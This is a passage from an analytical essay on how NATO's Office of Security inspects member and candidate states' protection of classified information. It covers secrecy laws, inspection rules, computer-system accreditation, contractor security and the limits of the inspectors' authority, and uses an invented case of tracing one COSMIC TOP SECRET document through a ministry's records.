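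Rules that also cover a country's own information are harder to defend, although there is a practical case for them. A candidate has few NATO papers, so inspectors have to judge it largely by how it treats its own secrets. The officials and registries that handle those secrets will probably handle NATO's later. But this justifies competent registries and sensible vetting more than a broad definition of what counts as secret. Slovenia's law classed information as restricted if its disclosure could harm the work of a single government agency. NATO's own definition of RESTRICTED is already vague, and similar wording applied to every agency in a government could cover almost anything embarrassing.

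The dates are evidence against blaming NATO for all of this. Hungary and Lithuania passed state-secrets laws in 1995 and Latvia in 1997, before the Membership Action Plan existed, and any new democracy with an army needs some law of this kind. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, objected most to vague wording added to Hungary's law in December 1999, nine months after the country joined NATO. Slovakia's cabinet withdrew its first bill in February 2001 after protests. The country had a law by May, and NATO still invited it to join in 2002. So candidates seem to have had more room to argue than the Romanian colonel suggested, and some governments probably used NATO as an excuse for provisions they wanted anyway.

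The European Union provides better evidence for Roberts's argument, because NATO could not pressure it as it could an applicant. In July 2000 the EU agreed to follow NATO's security policy as part of a cooperation agreement. In August it excluded a large number of classified documents from its public-access rules, and in March 2001 it adopted security regulations that copied NATO's. Member states had to apply these regulations at home too, including those that had never joined NATO.

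Roberts was right about the secrecy of the rules themselves, and NATO has since largely conceded the point. The edition of the old policy in NATO (1972) is now stamped as declassified and publicly disclosed, with a reference to a 2008 Council document. The 2012 directive carries a similar stamp, and Estonia and Ukraine have put translations of the current rules online. NATO's security has not visibly suffered. Legislators in a candidate country can now compare a bill with the text it is said to follow, which would have been especially useful in the Romanian Senate in 2002.

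### The day a candidate becomes a member

Before accession, NATO has more leverage than the candidate. It can withhold some or all documents, and any existing member can veto the candidate's entry. The candidate's government usually has a deadline, such as a summit, and will push difficult laws through parliament to meet it. The NOS does not need to make threats because the candidate already knows what it might lose after a bad survey.

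After a country joins NATO, the NOS still inspects it, but the country now sits on the Security Committee and the Council, and can block any Council decision against it. Allies can be more careful about what they send the new member, but they can no longer withhold membership.

In the late 1990s Hungary had to satisfy NATO before it could join. In 2023 it was one of two members holding up Sweden's entry, as noted in *NATO the Frenemy Within*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis which complained that some member governments had become a problem for the alliance. Although that dispute was not about protecting secrets, a government that can delay another country's membership for more than a year has little reason to fear an unfavourable report on its registries.

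The pressure before accession has some lasting effects. Bulgaria's commission was still issuing instructions under the 2002 law nearly two decades later, and a parliament that wanted to abolish the commission would have to do so openly. Routine work is easier to neglect, because a government can leave vetting posts vacant or let its own inspections lapse without repealing anything. Once the country is a member, the NOS can only report the neglect and ask the government to correct it.

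## What the inspectors examine under the present rules

The NOS currently inspects under the authority of the security policy that NATO (2020) issued in November 2020 to replace one from 2002. Paragraph 9(f) of the policy's Enclosure B makes the office responsible for periodic inspections of "security systems" in the member nations, in NATO's civil bodies and in two military headquarters. A security system is everything a country uses to protect NATO classified information, including its secrecy law, vetting office, registries, computers and own inspectors.

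The mandate is broader than the one the Council gave the Security Bureau in 1953, but the policy sets no interval for inspections of nations. Visiting each of the 32 members every two years, as planned in 1956, would take sixteen visits a year, in addition to inspections of NATO's own bodies and surveys of partners. The NOS probably visits members less often than that, unless its staff has grown a great deal.

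The two military headquarters are Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe, which commands NATO's operations, and the headquarters of the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, which prepares its forces for the future. Both commands have their own security authorities. NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024) groups these with the NOS as "NATO Security Authorities". (CIS stands for communication and information systems.) The commands' authorities presumably oversee the smaller headquarters beneath them, much as a national security authority oversees ministries, so the NOS can also check the military side by inspecting the bodies at the top.

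### The national inspectors and the 24-month rule

National authorities still do most of the inspecting, as they have since 1956. Under the 2020 policy, each national security authority must have organisations at all levels inspected periodically. It must inspect any organisation that holds COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL information (atomic information that allies share within NATO) at least every 24 months, unless the NOS has done so in that time. The arrangements of the late 1950s were stricter in one respect, because national authorities had to inspect every COSMIC sub-registry once a year.

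Suppose a country has 40 organisations holding such information. Its authority has to inspect about 20 of them a year. If the NOS visits four during an inspection, the authority may inspect only the other 36 over the two years.

This exemption saves work, but it can prevent the best test of national inspectors, which is to visit a place they have just inspected and see whether they missed anything. If the authority skips a site because the NOS has been there, it has no findings to compare with those of the NOS. An authority is free to inspect the site anyway, and a careful one might do so to allow the comparison.

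The 24-month limit doesn't apply to an organisation whose most sensitive NATO papers are NATO SECRET, even though their disclosure would by definition do grave damage. The rules require only that visits to these organisations be "periodic". An inspector can record a clear breach if a ministry with COSMIC TOP SECRET papers has gone 31 months without a visit. But if a shipyard with NATO SECRET drawings has gone five years without one, the inspector has to argue that this is too long, and the authority can reply that other visits were more urgent.

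It is worth asking a national authority early on for a list of every organisation that holds NATO classified information, with the highest classification level each one holds and the date of its last inspection. If the authority can't produce the list, it doesn't know what it is supposed to be protecting.

### People, paper and buildings

Inspectors from Brussels can check whether a country's vetting office followed its own procedure and whether its decisions reached the people who control access. They can't repeat the vetting itself, because they would need the country's police and intelligence files, which no government would give an international official in order to check a clerk's clearance.

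For example, an inspector could compare a defence ministry's list of people allowed to read NATO SECRET papers with the national record of clearances. It is a problem if someone is on the first list but not the second, or is still on the first after retiring or changing jobs. The inspector could then ask for a few vetting files, with the sensitive contents removed, to check whether each step was completed before the government granted the clearance.

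Need-to-know is harder to verify than a clearance because no certificate records it. The inspector has to ask the head of an office why each person on the list needs access. If 60 people can open a file on submarine detection and only eight work on submarines, the other 52 probably have access because adding the whole department was easier than deciding who should have it. Even if all 60 hold valid clearances, the unneeded access is a risk. The 2024 directive warns that insiders know an organisation's weaknesses, have more time than an outsider, and use legitimate privileges to reach what they want.

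The directive also requires organisations to record who attended security training and each person's acknowledgement that they understood it. These records are easy to inspect but also easy to fake. A better test is to ask an official, without warning, what they would do if they found a NATO SECRET document on a photocopier.

The detailed rules on registries and on destroying papers are in the directive on the security of information, whose 2012 edition NATO called "binding and mandatory" for its members, commands and agencies. An inspector can test a registry in two ways. They can pick an entry in the register and ask to see the document, which finds missing papers, or pick a document from the shelf and look for its entry, which finds papers that nobody registered. A registry that has prepared for the first test might fail the second, because staff preparing for a visit tend to look for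 the papers on their list.

Physical security is easy to observe directly. Inspectors can see whether a safe is of an approved type and ask who knows its combination. They can also set off an alarm and time the guards' response. But a single test shows only how the guards respond when they expect inspectors. The alarm company's records of false alarms and response times over the previous year would be better evidence of how they usually respond.

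At the national level, the inspectors use these findings to judge whether the authority would have noticed the same faults. One unlocked cabinet might be one official's mistake. But if inspectors find unlocked cabinets in three ministries, and the authority's own reports on those ministries mention none, either the national inspections are superficial or standards have slipped since they took place.

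### Computer systems

The 2024 directive is the fullest public source on what an inspector could ask about computers. The Security Committee approved it under a silence procedure, in which a text passes if no member objects by a deadline. The cover names a responsible official from the NOS's Security and Policy Oversight Branch, which also carries out the inspections. The directive binds NATO bodies, member nations and outside entities that own, build, run or support systems handling NATO classified information.

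A system needs security accreditation, or a national equivalent, before it may handle this information. Accreditation is a formal finding that the system protects the information as the rules require, and that the risk remaining after all protective measures is acceptable. The directive divides the work between several roles, each of which produces documents.

| Role | What it does | What an inspector could ask to see |
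|---|---|---|
| Operational authority | Says what the system is for, owns its risks and authorises it to run | An authorisation dated after the accreditation |
| Planning and implementation authority | Designs and builds the system | Security requirements written before the building began |
| Provider | Runs the system from day to day | Inventories of its software, firmware and hardware |
| Security officer | Keeps the record of authorised users and sees that someone reviews the logs | The record itself, and notes of what the log reviews found |
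| Accreditation authority | Sets the conditions, approves the documents, accredits the system and oversees it afterwards | The accreditation statement and any audit reports |

One organisation may fill several of these roles, but the accreditation authority has to stay separate from all the others. Otherwise, officials under pressure to get a network running could decide for themselves that it was safe. For similar reasons, the directive separates the administrators who run a system from the staff who oversee its security. An administrator may be able to alter the system's logs, and NATO warns that logs left on a compromised system may not be reliable enough for an investigation. Inspectors can't tell from an organisation chart whether the separation is real, because in a small ministry the security officer may sit next to the administrator and depend on them to explain the logs.

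The accreditation authority can also grant an interim accreditation, which must list its conditions and the work still needed for a full one. This is useful when a system is needed quickly and its remaining faults are minor, but it also lets a country put off fixing problems that nobody wants to pay for. An inspector can check the dates on a country's interim accreditations to find systems that have gone years without a full one.

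Exceptions to the minimum requirements leave similar records. Only the accreditation authority may allow one, after a formal risk assessment has shown that other measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A long list of exceptions may mean that the rules fit the country's systems badly, or that its accreditation authority grants them too readily. A country that reports no exceptions may have excellent systems, but it is at least as likely to have left exceptions unrecorded.

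#### Who can open what

The directive describes four modes of operation for systems that handle information at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above, which differ in how much the users have in common.

| Mode | Clearance | Need-to-know |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Every user is cleared to the highest level on the system | Every user needs all the information |
| System high | As above | Users need different parts, and individuals may decide who sees what |
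| Compartmented | As above | Users need different parts, and a central authority formally controls access |
| Multi-level | Some users have lower clearances | Users need different parts |

A multi-level system may not handle COSMIC TOP SECRET information if any of its users has no clearance. The other modes rely more on clearances, because everyone who can log in may lawfully see information at the highest level on the system if they need it.

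An inspector can compare a system's declared mode with the people who use it. The label "dedicated" is plausible for a network used by six planners working on one operation. If the network has 400 users in eleven departments, the label is probably wrong, because they are unlikely to all need everything on it. The error matters because designers base the controls on the mode. If they assume that every user needs every document, they have little reason to stop one user from opening another's files.

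The user record allows more exact checks. Security officers must ensure that it lists everyone authorised to use any part of the system and the extent of each authorisation. They must also ensure that these people have the clearance and need-to-know that the mode requires. The inspector can bring the names of five people who left the ministry last year and ask when their accounts closed. The inspector can also ask which users opened a particular sensitive document in a given week. Under the directive, a system should account for all access to information, so if the ministry could not say who had opened the document, that would be a finding even if nobody had misused it.

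A national authority must approve some equipment before it can be used on these systems: encryption equipment, operating systems, firewalls and similar barriers between networks, and equipment that prevents eavesdroppers from picking up stray electronic signals. The inspector can read the model and version from a firewall and check that the approval covers both. Letting an approval go out of date is an easy mistake, since software changes faster than the paperwork, and it may be less dangerous than keeping old software to match the certificate.

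Cryptography is also the field where individual allies do some of NATO's technical work. Four agencies under the Military Committee evaluate encryption products, assess the vulnerability of systems, and distribute and account for keys. The United States organises and staffs two of them, and the United Kingdom the other two. Here the members seem to accept that a few countries have expertise an international office could not easily build, and seem willing to depend on it.

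#### How far the NOS can go on a national network

The directive lets auditors use methods such as interviews, document reviews, vulnerability scans, searches for signs that an intruder is already in the system, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the owner's permission. But auditors work under the relevant accreditation authority and in coordination with it. For a national system, that authority is a national body or its delegate.

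The NOS shares responsibility for ensuring that members apply the directive, but it probably can't scan a Portuguese ministry's network on its own initiative. It can ask the Portuguese accreditation authority when it last tested the network, what it found and what the ministry did about it.

An examination of this kind can miss a great deal. If a competent accreditation authority with good records has overlooked an intruder, inspectors will not find the intruder by reading its test reports, though they might through a technical search. But few governments would let foreign specialists probe a network that also carries national secrets, and the specialists would learn how to attack it. If the NOS insisted on technical access, it might get no access at all.

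The directive is also softer on members than on NATO's own bodies.

| Activity | NATO bodies | Member nations |
|---|---|---|
| Security training for users | At least once a year | The same frequency, as a recommendation |
| Testing plans for recovery after a breakdown or disaster | At least every two years | The same frequency, as a recommendation |
| Formal process for managing security risks | Mandatory | Optional, though NATO encourages it |

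Each year, NATO's bodies must also draw up a plan for auditing their systems and send their security authority an overview of which systems are accredited. Under the directive, a security incident procedure can begin in one of these bodies if it runs an unaccredited system with classified information on it, leaves a fault uncorrected from one inspection to the next, or sends the annual documents more than six months late.

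The same difference appeared throughout the 1974 rules, and it affects what an inspector can write. If a NATO agency last tested its recovery plan four years ago, the inspector can report a broken rule, but if a member's foreign ministry did the same, the inspector can only point out that it ignored a recommendation, and the ministry may have documented a reason for doing so. This doesn't necessarily mean that members protect their systems less well. The larger ones almost certainly employ more specialists than NATO does, and some may test their networks far more often than the directive recommends.

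### Contractors

NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) also binds members, commands and agencies. Its most significant changes from the previous edition included those to the rules on inviting bids and on negotiating and placing contracts. Under the wider policy, firms and their customers must protect classified information at every stage of a contract, from bidding to termination.

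The early and late stages of a contract deserve an inspector's attention because many people already watch a contract in progress. Suppose five companies bid for a classified radar project, and all five receive NATO SECRET specifications so that they can work out a price. Once the contract is awarded, the four losing bidders have no reason to keep the papers, and no customer is in regular contact with them. An inspector could ask the ministry for proof that each of the four returned or destroyed its copies.

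At the national level, the inspector would look at how the designated security authority supervises firms. Useful evidence includes the list of companies with facility clearances, the dates of their last inspections and the number of clearances the authority has suspended. Few suspensions could mean that the country's firms are careful, or that the authority doesn't want to make a shipyard lose its largest contract. Reading the reports on a few firms with repeated faults would help the inspector tell which.

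Companies increasingly run computer systems for governments as well as making equipment for them. When an organisation hires a firm to run a system, the 2024 directive has the parties put the security requirements into a contract or service agreement and state who is responsible for each. An inspector could ask both sides who performs a routine duty, such as removing a former employee's access, and would learn that nobody does it if each names the other.

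For its own systems, NATO sometimes accepts a supplier's compliance with an international standard as evidence of good security. The accreditation authority must agree in each case, and the supplier must hand over any technical, procedural or financial document that NATO asks for. A certificate cannot replace a formal evaluation of the product. This arrangement is sensible because it saves NATO some work while preserving its right to see the documents behind the certificate. NATO needs that right because a commercial auditor may have checked a different part of the company.

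### Choosing where to look

The policy's mandate is a single sub-paragraph that doesn't specify how long a national inspection lasts, how large the team is or which sites it visits. Since inspectors enter only with the government's permission, the national security authority must at least help to arrange the programme. Because the office has report templates and a database of corrective actions, inspectors probably raise similar subjects in each country and arrive knowing what the last team found.

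A team with limited time would do best to begin with the authority's own files. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 200 organisations holding NATO classified information and that ten of them have serious faults. If the inspectors visit five organisations chosen at random, they have about a 23% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. In the time one more visit would take, they might read the authority's latest reports on 50 organisations. If they also choose these at random, there is about a 95% chance that the 50 include at least one of the ten.

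The reports help only if the national inspectors noticed the faults and wrote them down, so the team also needs to visit some sites, preferably ones that the authority recently described as satisfactory. Five visits are too few to find most of the bad organisations, but they may show that the authority's reports are unreliable. If the team finds serious faults at two of five sites that the authority rated well, it has reason to doubt the other 195 assessments.

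These calculations assume that the inspectors choose the sites. If the host picks all five, it can leave out the ten bad ones, and the team will not see any of them however long it stays. As a compromise, the NOS could name, say, fifteen sites and let the host remove a few for practical reasons, such as a military exercise or building work, and the team could then ask about those. Short notice also matters, but less than one might think, because a ministry can lock its cabinets and tidy its registers in a week but would struggle to invent two years of receipts, log reviews and training records that agree with one another.

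### Following one document

An invented case shows what inspectors can learn from a single document. In March 2021, NATO's staff in Brussels sent copy 14 of a COSMIC TOP SECRET plan to the Danish foreign ministry. In 2026, an NOS inspector arrives in Copenhagen with the copy number, which should let her trace that copy from its arrival to its disposal.

She begins at the registry. The register should show the day the plan arrived, and a receipt should record each later move, from the central registry to the ministry's sub-registry and from there to an official. The official's receipt is missing. He may have taken the plan and forgotten to sign, or it may never have reached him. Nobody can say who was responsible for the plan, or what happened to it, from the time the sub-registry signed for it until it next appears in a record.

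Next she asks who has read it. The access list has seven names. Six held a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance when they read the plan, but the seventh person's had expired two months earlier. He is probably as trustworthy as before, but she worries that the registry gave him the plan without noticing, and that the vetting office may have a backlog. She asks the national authority how many people across the government have kept their access after their clearances expired. If the answer is three, the ministry has made a small mistake, but if it is 300, Denmark needs more vetting staff, and no amount of care in the registry would have prevented the problem.

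The plan was kept on the fourth floor in a safe of an approved type, with a working alarm. But nobody changed the combination when a deputy head of department left in 2022, so he could have opened the safe for as long as he could still get into the building. There is no sign that he did. Still, an investigator looking into a leak would have to start with everyone who might have read the plan, which is now more people than were supposed to.

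Someone also wrote a two-page summary of the plan for the minister. The summary repeats some of the plan's most sensitive points, so it needs the same protection. It should have its own number and be written on a computer accredited for the plan's classification level. The inspector finds no entry for it in the register, and the network's logs show that an official created the file on a system accredited only up to NATO SECRET. This may be the most serious fault she finds, because the registry was guarding the paper copy of the plan while some of its most sensitive points sat on a less secure network, where far more people might have been able to open the file.

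Finally, the ministry says that it destroyed copy 14 in June 2024. She asks for the destruction certificate and receives a signed one. But the ministry's December 2024 count of its COSMIC papers lists copy 14 as present, so the two records can't both be right. Most likely, whoever did the count copied the previous year's list without opening the safe. But someone may instead have signed the certificate without watching the destruction, and the copy may still have existed in December. If it did, nobody now knows where it is. Without a certificate, she couldn't have told whether the document had been destroyed or stolen.

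These faults are all in one ministry, but her job is to examine the Danish system. The ministry holds COSMIC TOP SECRET papers, so the national authority should have inspected it at least twice since the plan arrived. She asks for both reports. If the early 2025 report lists the contradictory records and the ministry has begun to correct its counts, the national system is working, though slowly. If the inspectors reported that everything was in order, she has found a weakness that could affect every other ministry they inspected.

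The inspector would have learned much less about a spy. Suppose one of the six cleared officials had a good reason to read the plan, photographed it at his desk and returned it the same afternoon. His clearance is valid, he signed the receipt, and the plan is back in the safe. An inspector could follow copy 14 through these accurate records without finding anything wrong.

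## How findings are handled and where the inspectors' authority ends

The inspector in the Danish example found that a receipt was missing, a clearance had expired, two records contradicted each other and a secret summary was on the wrong network. She can report these problems but can't order the foreign ministry to fix them, because the Council agreed in 1955 that NATO's inspectors have no authority within national systems. What happens next depends on who reads her report, how much of it they see, and what they can do if Denmark ignores it.

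### From the visit to the Council

The national security authority is probably the first to hear an inspector's initial findings, before the inspector leaves the country. In May 2012, an inspector from the NATO Office of Security went to Skopje with the NATO team assessing Macedonia (now North Macedonia), then a candidate for membership. *Inspection visit by the NATO Office of Security (NOS)* (2012), a notice from the country's security authority, the Directorate for Security of Classified Information, reports that the inspector examined the directorate and the registries in ministries and other state bodies, and that the initial assessment was positive. The results would show how the protection of classified information had developed since the previous inspection, and would go into NATO's final report on the country's preparations for membership.

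Members receive a formal report later. In June 2020 the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that his ministry was still waiting for reports from an EU inspection and a NATO inspection. Both had arrived by 21 September, when he wrote to parliament again. In that letter, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), he explained that both organisations inspect their members periodically and that inspectors study, among other things, a country's laws and regulations on information security.

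The NOS probably lets an authority check a draft for errors, as auditors commonly do. The missing receipt in Copenhagen might turn up in another folder, and if the report still listed it as missing, the Danes would have an excuse to dismiss the rest. But seeing the draft also lets a government bargain over wording. A finding that national inspectors overlooked serious faults could become a remark that national inspections could be stronger, and later readers would not know that it had changed.

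Once the report is final, the NOS can record the corrective actions in its database, and the next inspection team can check them. The policy's paragraph on inspections sets no deadline for corrections. If the next visit is four years away, a fault can last that long unless someone in Brussels keeps asking about it.

Under paragraph 9(e) of Enclosure B to the 2020 policy, the NOS informs the Security Committee, the Secretary General and the Chair of the Military Committee "as appropriate". The NOS therefore judges what each of them needs to know. This is partly sensible, because the Secretary General does not need to hear about a single safe's combination, and a flood of small findings would hide the important ones. But a government that dislikes a finding can try to persuade the NOS that it is too minor to pass on. The Secretary General may not welcome the finding either, since he needs every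 government's agreement for most of what he does and will not want to complain about a country's registries while asking it for troops.

Suppose the Danish authority rejects the report, insisting that its own inspection in early 2025 was sound and that the contradictory count was one clerk's mistake. Under paragraph 14 of the policy, unresolved differences, presumably including disputed findings, go to the Security Committee. The committee is not entirely neutral, since its chair's own office wrote the report and the other national authorities may want the benefit of the doubt themselves one day. But its members know the subject, and a Danish delegate would find it harder to explain away a doubtful destruction certificate to 31 specialists than to a busy minister.

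The committee reports to the Council, where Denmark could block any decision it opposes. Few disputes probably reach the Council, because a government can ignore a recommendation without contesting it. It can accept the recommendation, promise to study it and then not fund the changes.

It is unclear how much of a country's report the other members see. The words "as appropriate" would allow the NOS to send them the whole report, a summary, or a general overview that names no country. The other members have a good claim to the whole report, because their documents are at risk. Norway, for example, can't decide whether to send Denmark its next sonar study if it knows only that most members meet the standard. But the full report lists Denmark's weaknesses, and sending it to every member carries the same risk as sharing any other secret. A short summary giving the number of serious faults and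 how many remain uncorrected would tell Norway most of what it needs and be of little use to a spy.

### What the treaty requires

The NATO members' security agreement legally requires them to protect one another's information. They concluded the present version in Brussels on 6 March 1997, and it entered into force on 16 August 1998, according to *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, a status page from the United States, which keeps the treaty's official records.

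Besides requiring an authority and common standards, the agreement requires each state to vet its own nationals before they see information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. Under the official text, NATO's *Verdrag tussen de Partijen bij het Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag* (1997), vetting must establish whether someone is loyal and trustworthy enough to have access without unacceptable risk. States must also help with one another's vetting on request. For example, if a Danish applicant spent five years in Lisbon, Denmark can ask Portugal about her.

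No article of the agreement gives anyone the right to inspect a member state or sets a penalty for a state that fails to protect what it receives. Article 4 comes closest to supervision, making the Secretary General responsible for ensuring that the relevant provisions are "applied by NATO". The agreement calls the states "the Parties" throughout, so the drafters could easily have written "by the Parties" if they had wanted him to supervise governments. He therefore has to ensure that a registry at NATO headquarters follows the agreement, but has no such duty for a national registry in Copenhagen.

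The need to check how well members protect information does not by itself entitle an official from Brussels to enter a Danish ministry. A lawyer for the NOS could argue, with some force, that common standards mean little if nobody compares one country's protection with another's. But members could do this by exchanging written reports, or by visiting one another as France, the United Kingdom and the United States did in 1952.

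Inspections rest on the Council's security policy. The Council decides by consensus, so every member has accepted that policy. National officials treat it as a source of obligations. In October 2025 a senior Dutch official signed Staatscourant's *Subtaak- en ondermandaatbesluit National Security Authority 2025* (2025), a decree on delegated powers within the Dutch national security authority that lists NATO's policy first among its legal grounds.

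Governments can also confuse the policy with the treaty. The Belgian government did so in the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi portant modification de la loi du 11 décembre 1998* (2022), a bill to reform Belgium's secrecy law, when it wrote that NATO's members had ratified the Council's 2002 policy through the security agreement. They can't have, because the agreement dates from 1997, five years before the policy. The mistake is understandable, because NATO reproduces the agreement as an enclosure to the policy. It may even help the inspectors if a government believes a treaty binds it to everything in the policy.

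Because the mandate rests on a policy, the allies could replace the whole text in November 2020 without asking thirty parliaments to ratify it. Belgium did not ratify the much shorter 1997 agreement until February 2002, and an agreement that gave foreign officials a right to enter defence ministries would have been much harder to ratify. The disadvantage is that the mandate has only as much force as governments choose to give it. If a government put off an inspection year after year, the NOS could complain to the Security Committee but could not cite a treaty article that the government had broken.

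Members that want stronger guarantees can negotiate them with one another, because Article 5 leaves them free to make further agreements about classified information they originate. Norway could therefore refuse to send Denmark certain national papers unless Norwegian officials may visit the registries that will hold them. Bilateral security agreements are already common. The Belgian government described them in its bill as essential, for most countries, to exchanging classified information outside the multilateral frameworks.

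### Other limits

NATO has separate rules for signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications), atomic information and information about US nuclear planning, which are among the most sensitive kinds. The agreement on atomic information, published in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2020), covers subjects such as civil defence against atomic attack and training in the use of atomic weapons, but excludes military reactors and naval nuclear propulsion. US authorities may add other information if they judge that NATO needs it and American law allows the transfer. The agreement has a security annex, which is still called "Confidential" although it is now public.

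The NOS still has some part in checking the organisations that hold atomic information, because the general policy's 24-month rule covers them and an NOS visit counts towards it. But the United States can decide for itself what to release, so a favourable NOS report on Danish registries doesn't oblige it to send Denmark anything. American officials may well trust their own assessment more.

Each country vets its own citizens. If the inspector concluded that the Danish vetting office was skipping interviews, she could report this, but neither she nor her director could cancel the clearances it had granted. Only the Danish authorities could review them, and until they did, Danes with doubtful clearances could keep reading other countries' papers.

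Members also decide whether to use the formal process for managing security risks that NATO's own bodies must follow. This matters most when a government accepts a risk that other countries share. For example, Denmark might run an ageing network for another year because replacing it now would cost too much. That may be a reasonable risk to take with Danish secrets, but the network also holds Norwegian documents, and Norway had no say in the decision.

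The 2020 policy lets members take part in NOS inspections of NATO's own bodies but has no such provision for inspections of nations. A Norwegian official can join a team inspecting a NATO agency, for example, but has no right to join one inspecting Denmark. Without allied observers, the alliance loses useful expertise. In 1952, visitors from allied governments noticed weaknesses partly because they did similar work at home. An allied observer would also know if someone later toned down the report. But the Danish government would reasonably wonder what else the Norwegian might learn, and its officials would probably say less with him in the room. A confident government could still invite an allied observer.

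### What makes a government act

Belgium provides good public evidence that inspections can help change a country's law, and that this can take decades. Its rules dated from a law of December 1998 and directives of May 2001. The law dealt mainly with clearances for people and companies. In practice the government had made its national security authority responsible for all aspects of protecting classified information, but the authority had no legal powers over the security of buildings or computer systems. The law also had only three levels of classification, while NATO used four. Officials who received information at NATO's lowest level had to treat it as more secret than it was, which made it harder to give to the people who needed it.

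NATO, the European Commission, the Council of the EU and the European Space Agency all inspected Belgium regularly. According to the bill in the Chambre des représentants de Belgique, they repeatedly recommended giving one authority full powers, so that it could also make their other recommendations binding. The NOS could only recommend changes to the Belgian authority, which apparently also lacked the power to make ministries adopt all of them.

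Belgium's parliament passed a reform on 7 April 2023 that added the fourth level, "restricted", and took effect on 31 December. The government also moved the national security authority, which several services had run together, to State Security, the civilian intelligence service (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 11 décembre 1998*, 2024). Romania had rushed its secrecy law through parliament in 2002, when it was hoping for an invitation to join NATO. Belgium, a founding member with NATO's headquarters in its capital, did not fix gaps in its own law until 2023.

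NATO's inspectors deserve only part of the credit. The bill mentions them alongside three other inspecting bodies and does not distinguish their findings from the others'. The government also needed a legal basis for the protected government service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and for managing Belgian encryption products that it had ordered in 2017. It worried that Belgian firms might lose classified contracts. The services that made up the national security authority had also wanted a thorough revision for many years.

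Some of those officials quite possibly encouraged the inspectors to make the recommendation. The head of an office with too few powers may find it easier to get this point into a foreign report than to convince a minister. That would not make the recommendation wrong, but it would mean that inspections work partly by strengthening people who already want the right changes, and would probably achieve less in a country where nobody in the security authority wants change.

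Even then, the government did not fully follow the advice. Its 2022 bill let State Security, military intelligence and the police keep some powers over classified information in their own organisations. The government may have had good reasons, since neighbouring countries did the same, and military intelligence presumably knows military buildings better than a civilian authority does. An international inspector can point out the drawbacks of divided responsibility, but the government decides whether to accept them.

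Reform has been slower still in Luxembourg. In March 2016 the government introduced a bill to strengthen and clarify the role of its national security authority and to make holders of classified documents more responsible for them. Parliament never finished its work on the bill, and in November 2025 the government introduced a new one to replace the country's 2004 secrecy law (Chambre des Députés, 2025). Any findings inspectors gave Luxembourg in the nine years between were not enough to get the first bill passed.

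The effect of reputation is harder to observe, because the Security Committee meets in private. The authority in Skopje clearly cared about it, since it announced the inspector's favourable first impression without waiting for NATO's final report. But the country was a candidate, and candidates gain more from a good result than members do. Among members, concern for reputation probably influences mainly the security officials, who meet colleagues from the other countries at least twice a year and depend on them for help with vetting, so a bad report is embarrassing. A finance minister who has never heard of the committee will not feel the same embarrassment about refusing to fund security improvements such as new safes.

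Other states can also respond to a country's poor security by sending it less information. The Dutch parliament raised this possibility after the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, criticised information security at the foreign ministry. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019) responded to concern about late accreditation of systems, including ones that the ministry needed for exchanging information with the EU and NATO. The following June, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020), members of parliament asked whether the ministry was missing information because five communication systems had no accreditation, and the minister answered only "No".

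He may have been right. The ministry could have received the same information on paper or through other systems, and allies may have judged that the risk was small. But he might not have known if he was wrong, because an ally that leaves the Netherlands off a distribution list doesn't have to say so. Withholding information is therefore a poor way to get a particular fault corrected, since a government can hardly respond to a penalty it hasn't noticed or that nobody has connected with its unaccredited systems.

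Withholding information also hurts the country that does it. If Norway stops sending sonar reports to Denmark, the Danish navy will be worse at finding submarines in waters that matter to both. Norway might do better to tell Denmark privately which papers it is holding back and what would have to change. Lost contracts are a more visible form of the same pressure, because a company that can't bid will complain to its own government. Belgium's government cited such losses when arguing for its bill, but as a possibility, not as something that had already happened.

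### Should the findings stay secret?

Supporters of confidentiality can argue that inspectors depend on the government's cooperation, because they need its permission to enter, have little time, and rely on what officials tell them. Suppose the head of the Danish authority admits to an inspector that 300 people have kept their access after their clearances expired. She might have needed weeks to discover this from the files. He tells her because he hopes her report will help him hire more vetting staff. If he expected the number to appear in a newspaper, he would answer her questions correctly but volunteer nothing. Publication would also help hostile intelligence services by revealing weaknesses, such as which ministry never reads its computer logs.

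Critics can reply that a government can easily ignore a report that no voter will ever see. The European Commission's examination of how Belgium supervised airport security, which was also a check on an overseer, is a good illustration. According to The Brussels Times' *Leaked EU inspections reports raised concerns about civil aviation security in Belgium*, two of the Commission's reports found that Belgian controls were not based on an explicit risk assessment. The Commission rated parts of the monitoring "not compliant with serious deficiencies" and found that the civil aviation authority had hardly monitored Brussels airport in recent years. In 2015 it recommended a full security inspection of every major Belgian airport at least once every 12 months.

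The EU had classified both reports at its lowest level, and the public learned about them only from a leak. Both make the same complaint about risk assessment, so confidential criticism in the first had not been enough to get the problem corrected before the second. But the reports show that inspectors can write bluntly when they expect few readers. This case and the slow reform of the secrecy law both come from Belgium, so they may reveal as much about Belgian government as about confidentiality.

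Which side is right depends largely on how many faults the inspectors can find without help. Suppose an authority knows of ten serious faults. If the findings stay secret, it tells the inspectors about nine, and the government corrects half of those, or 4.5 on average. If the findings are published, the government corrects 80% of what the inspectors report, but the authority admits to only four faults, so 3.2 are corrected, fewer than under secrecy. But if the inspectors could find six of the ten on their own from registers and logs, publication would lead to 4.8 corrections, slightly more than secrecy. These figures are invented, and nobody outside NATO has the data to replace them. Since NOS inspectors have short visits and probably little technical access, they are likely to depend heavily on the authority's candour, which favours keeping the detailed reports secret.

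Keeping everything secret is much harder to justify. The Dutch parliament publicly discussed five unaccredited systems at the foreign ministry, and a spy would gain little from that number without knowing which systems they were. Governments already reveal parts of NATO's findings when it suits them, as Belgium did when it wanted a new law, and they can keep quiet about an inspection that goes badly.

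NATO could publish the date of each country's last inspection and the number of recommendations still outstanding after two years. The risk is that newspapers would rank the countries, and governments would press the NOS to make fewer recommendations or to declare old ones complete. Giving the figures only to the 32 governments would reduce that risk and would inform the people who decide whether to share documents with a country such as Denmark.

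## 2008 to 2026: leaks from inspected states and what they show

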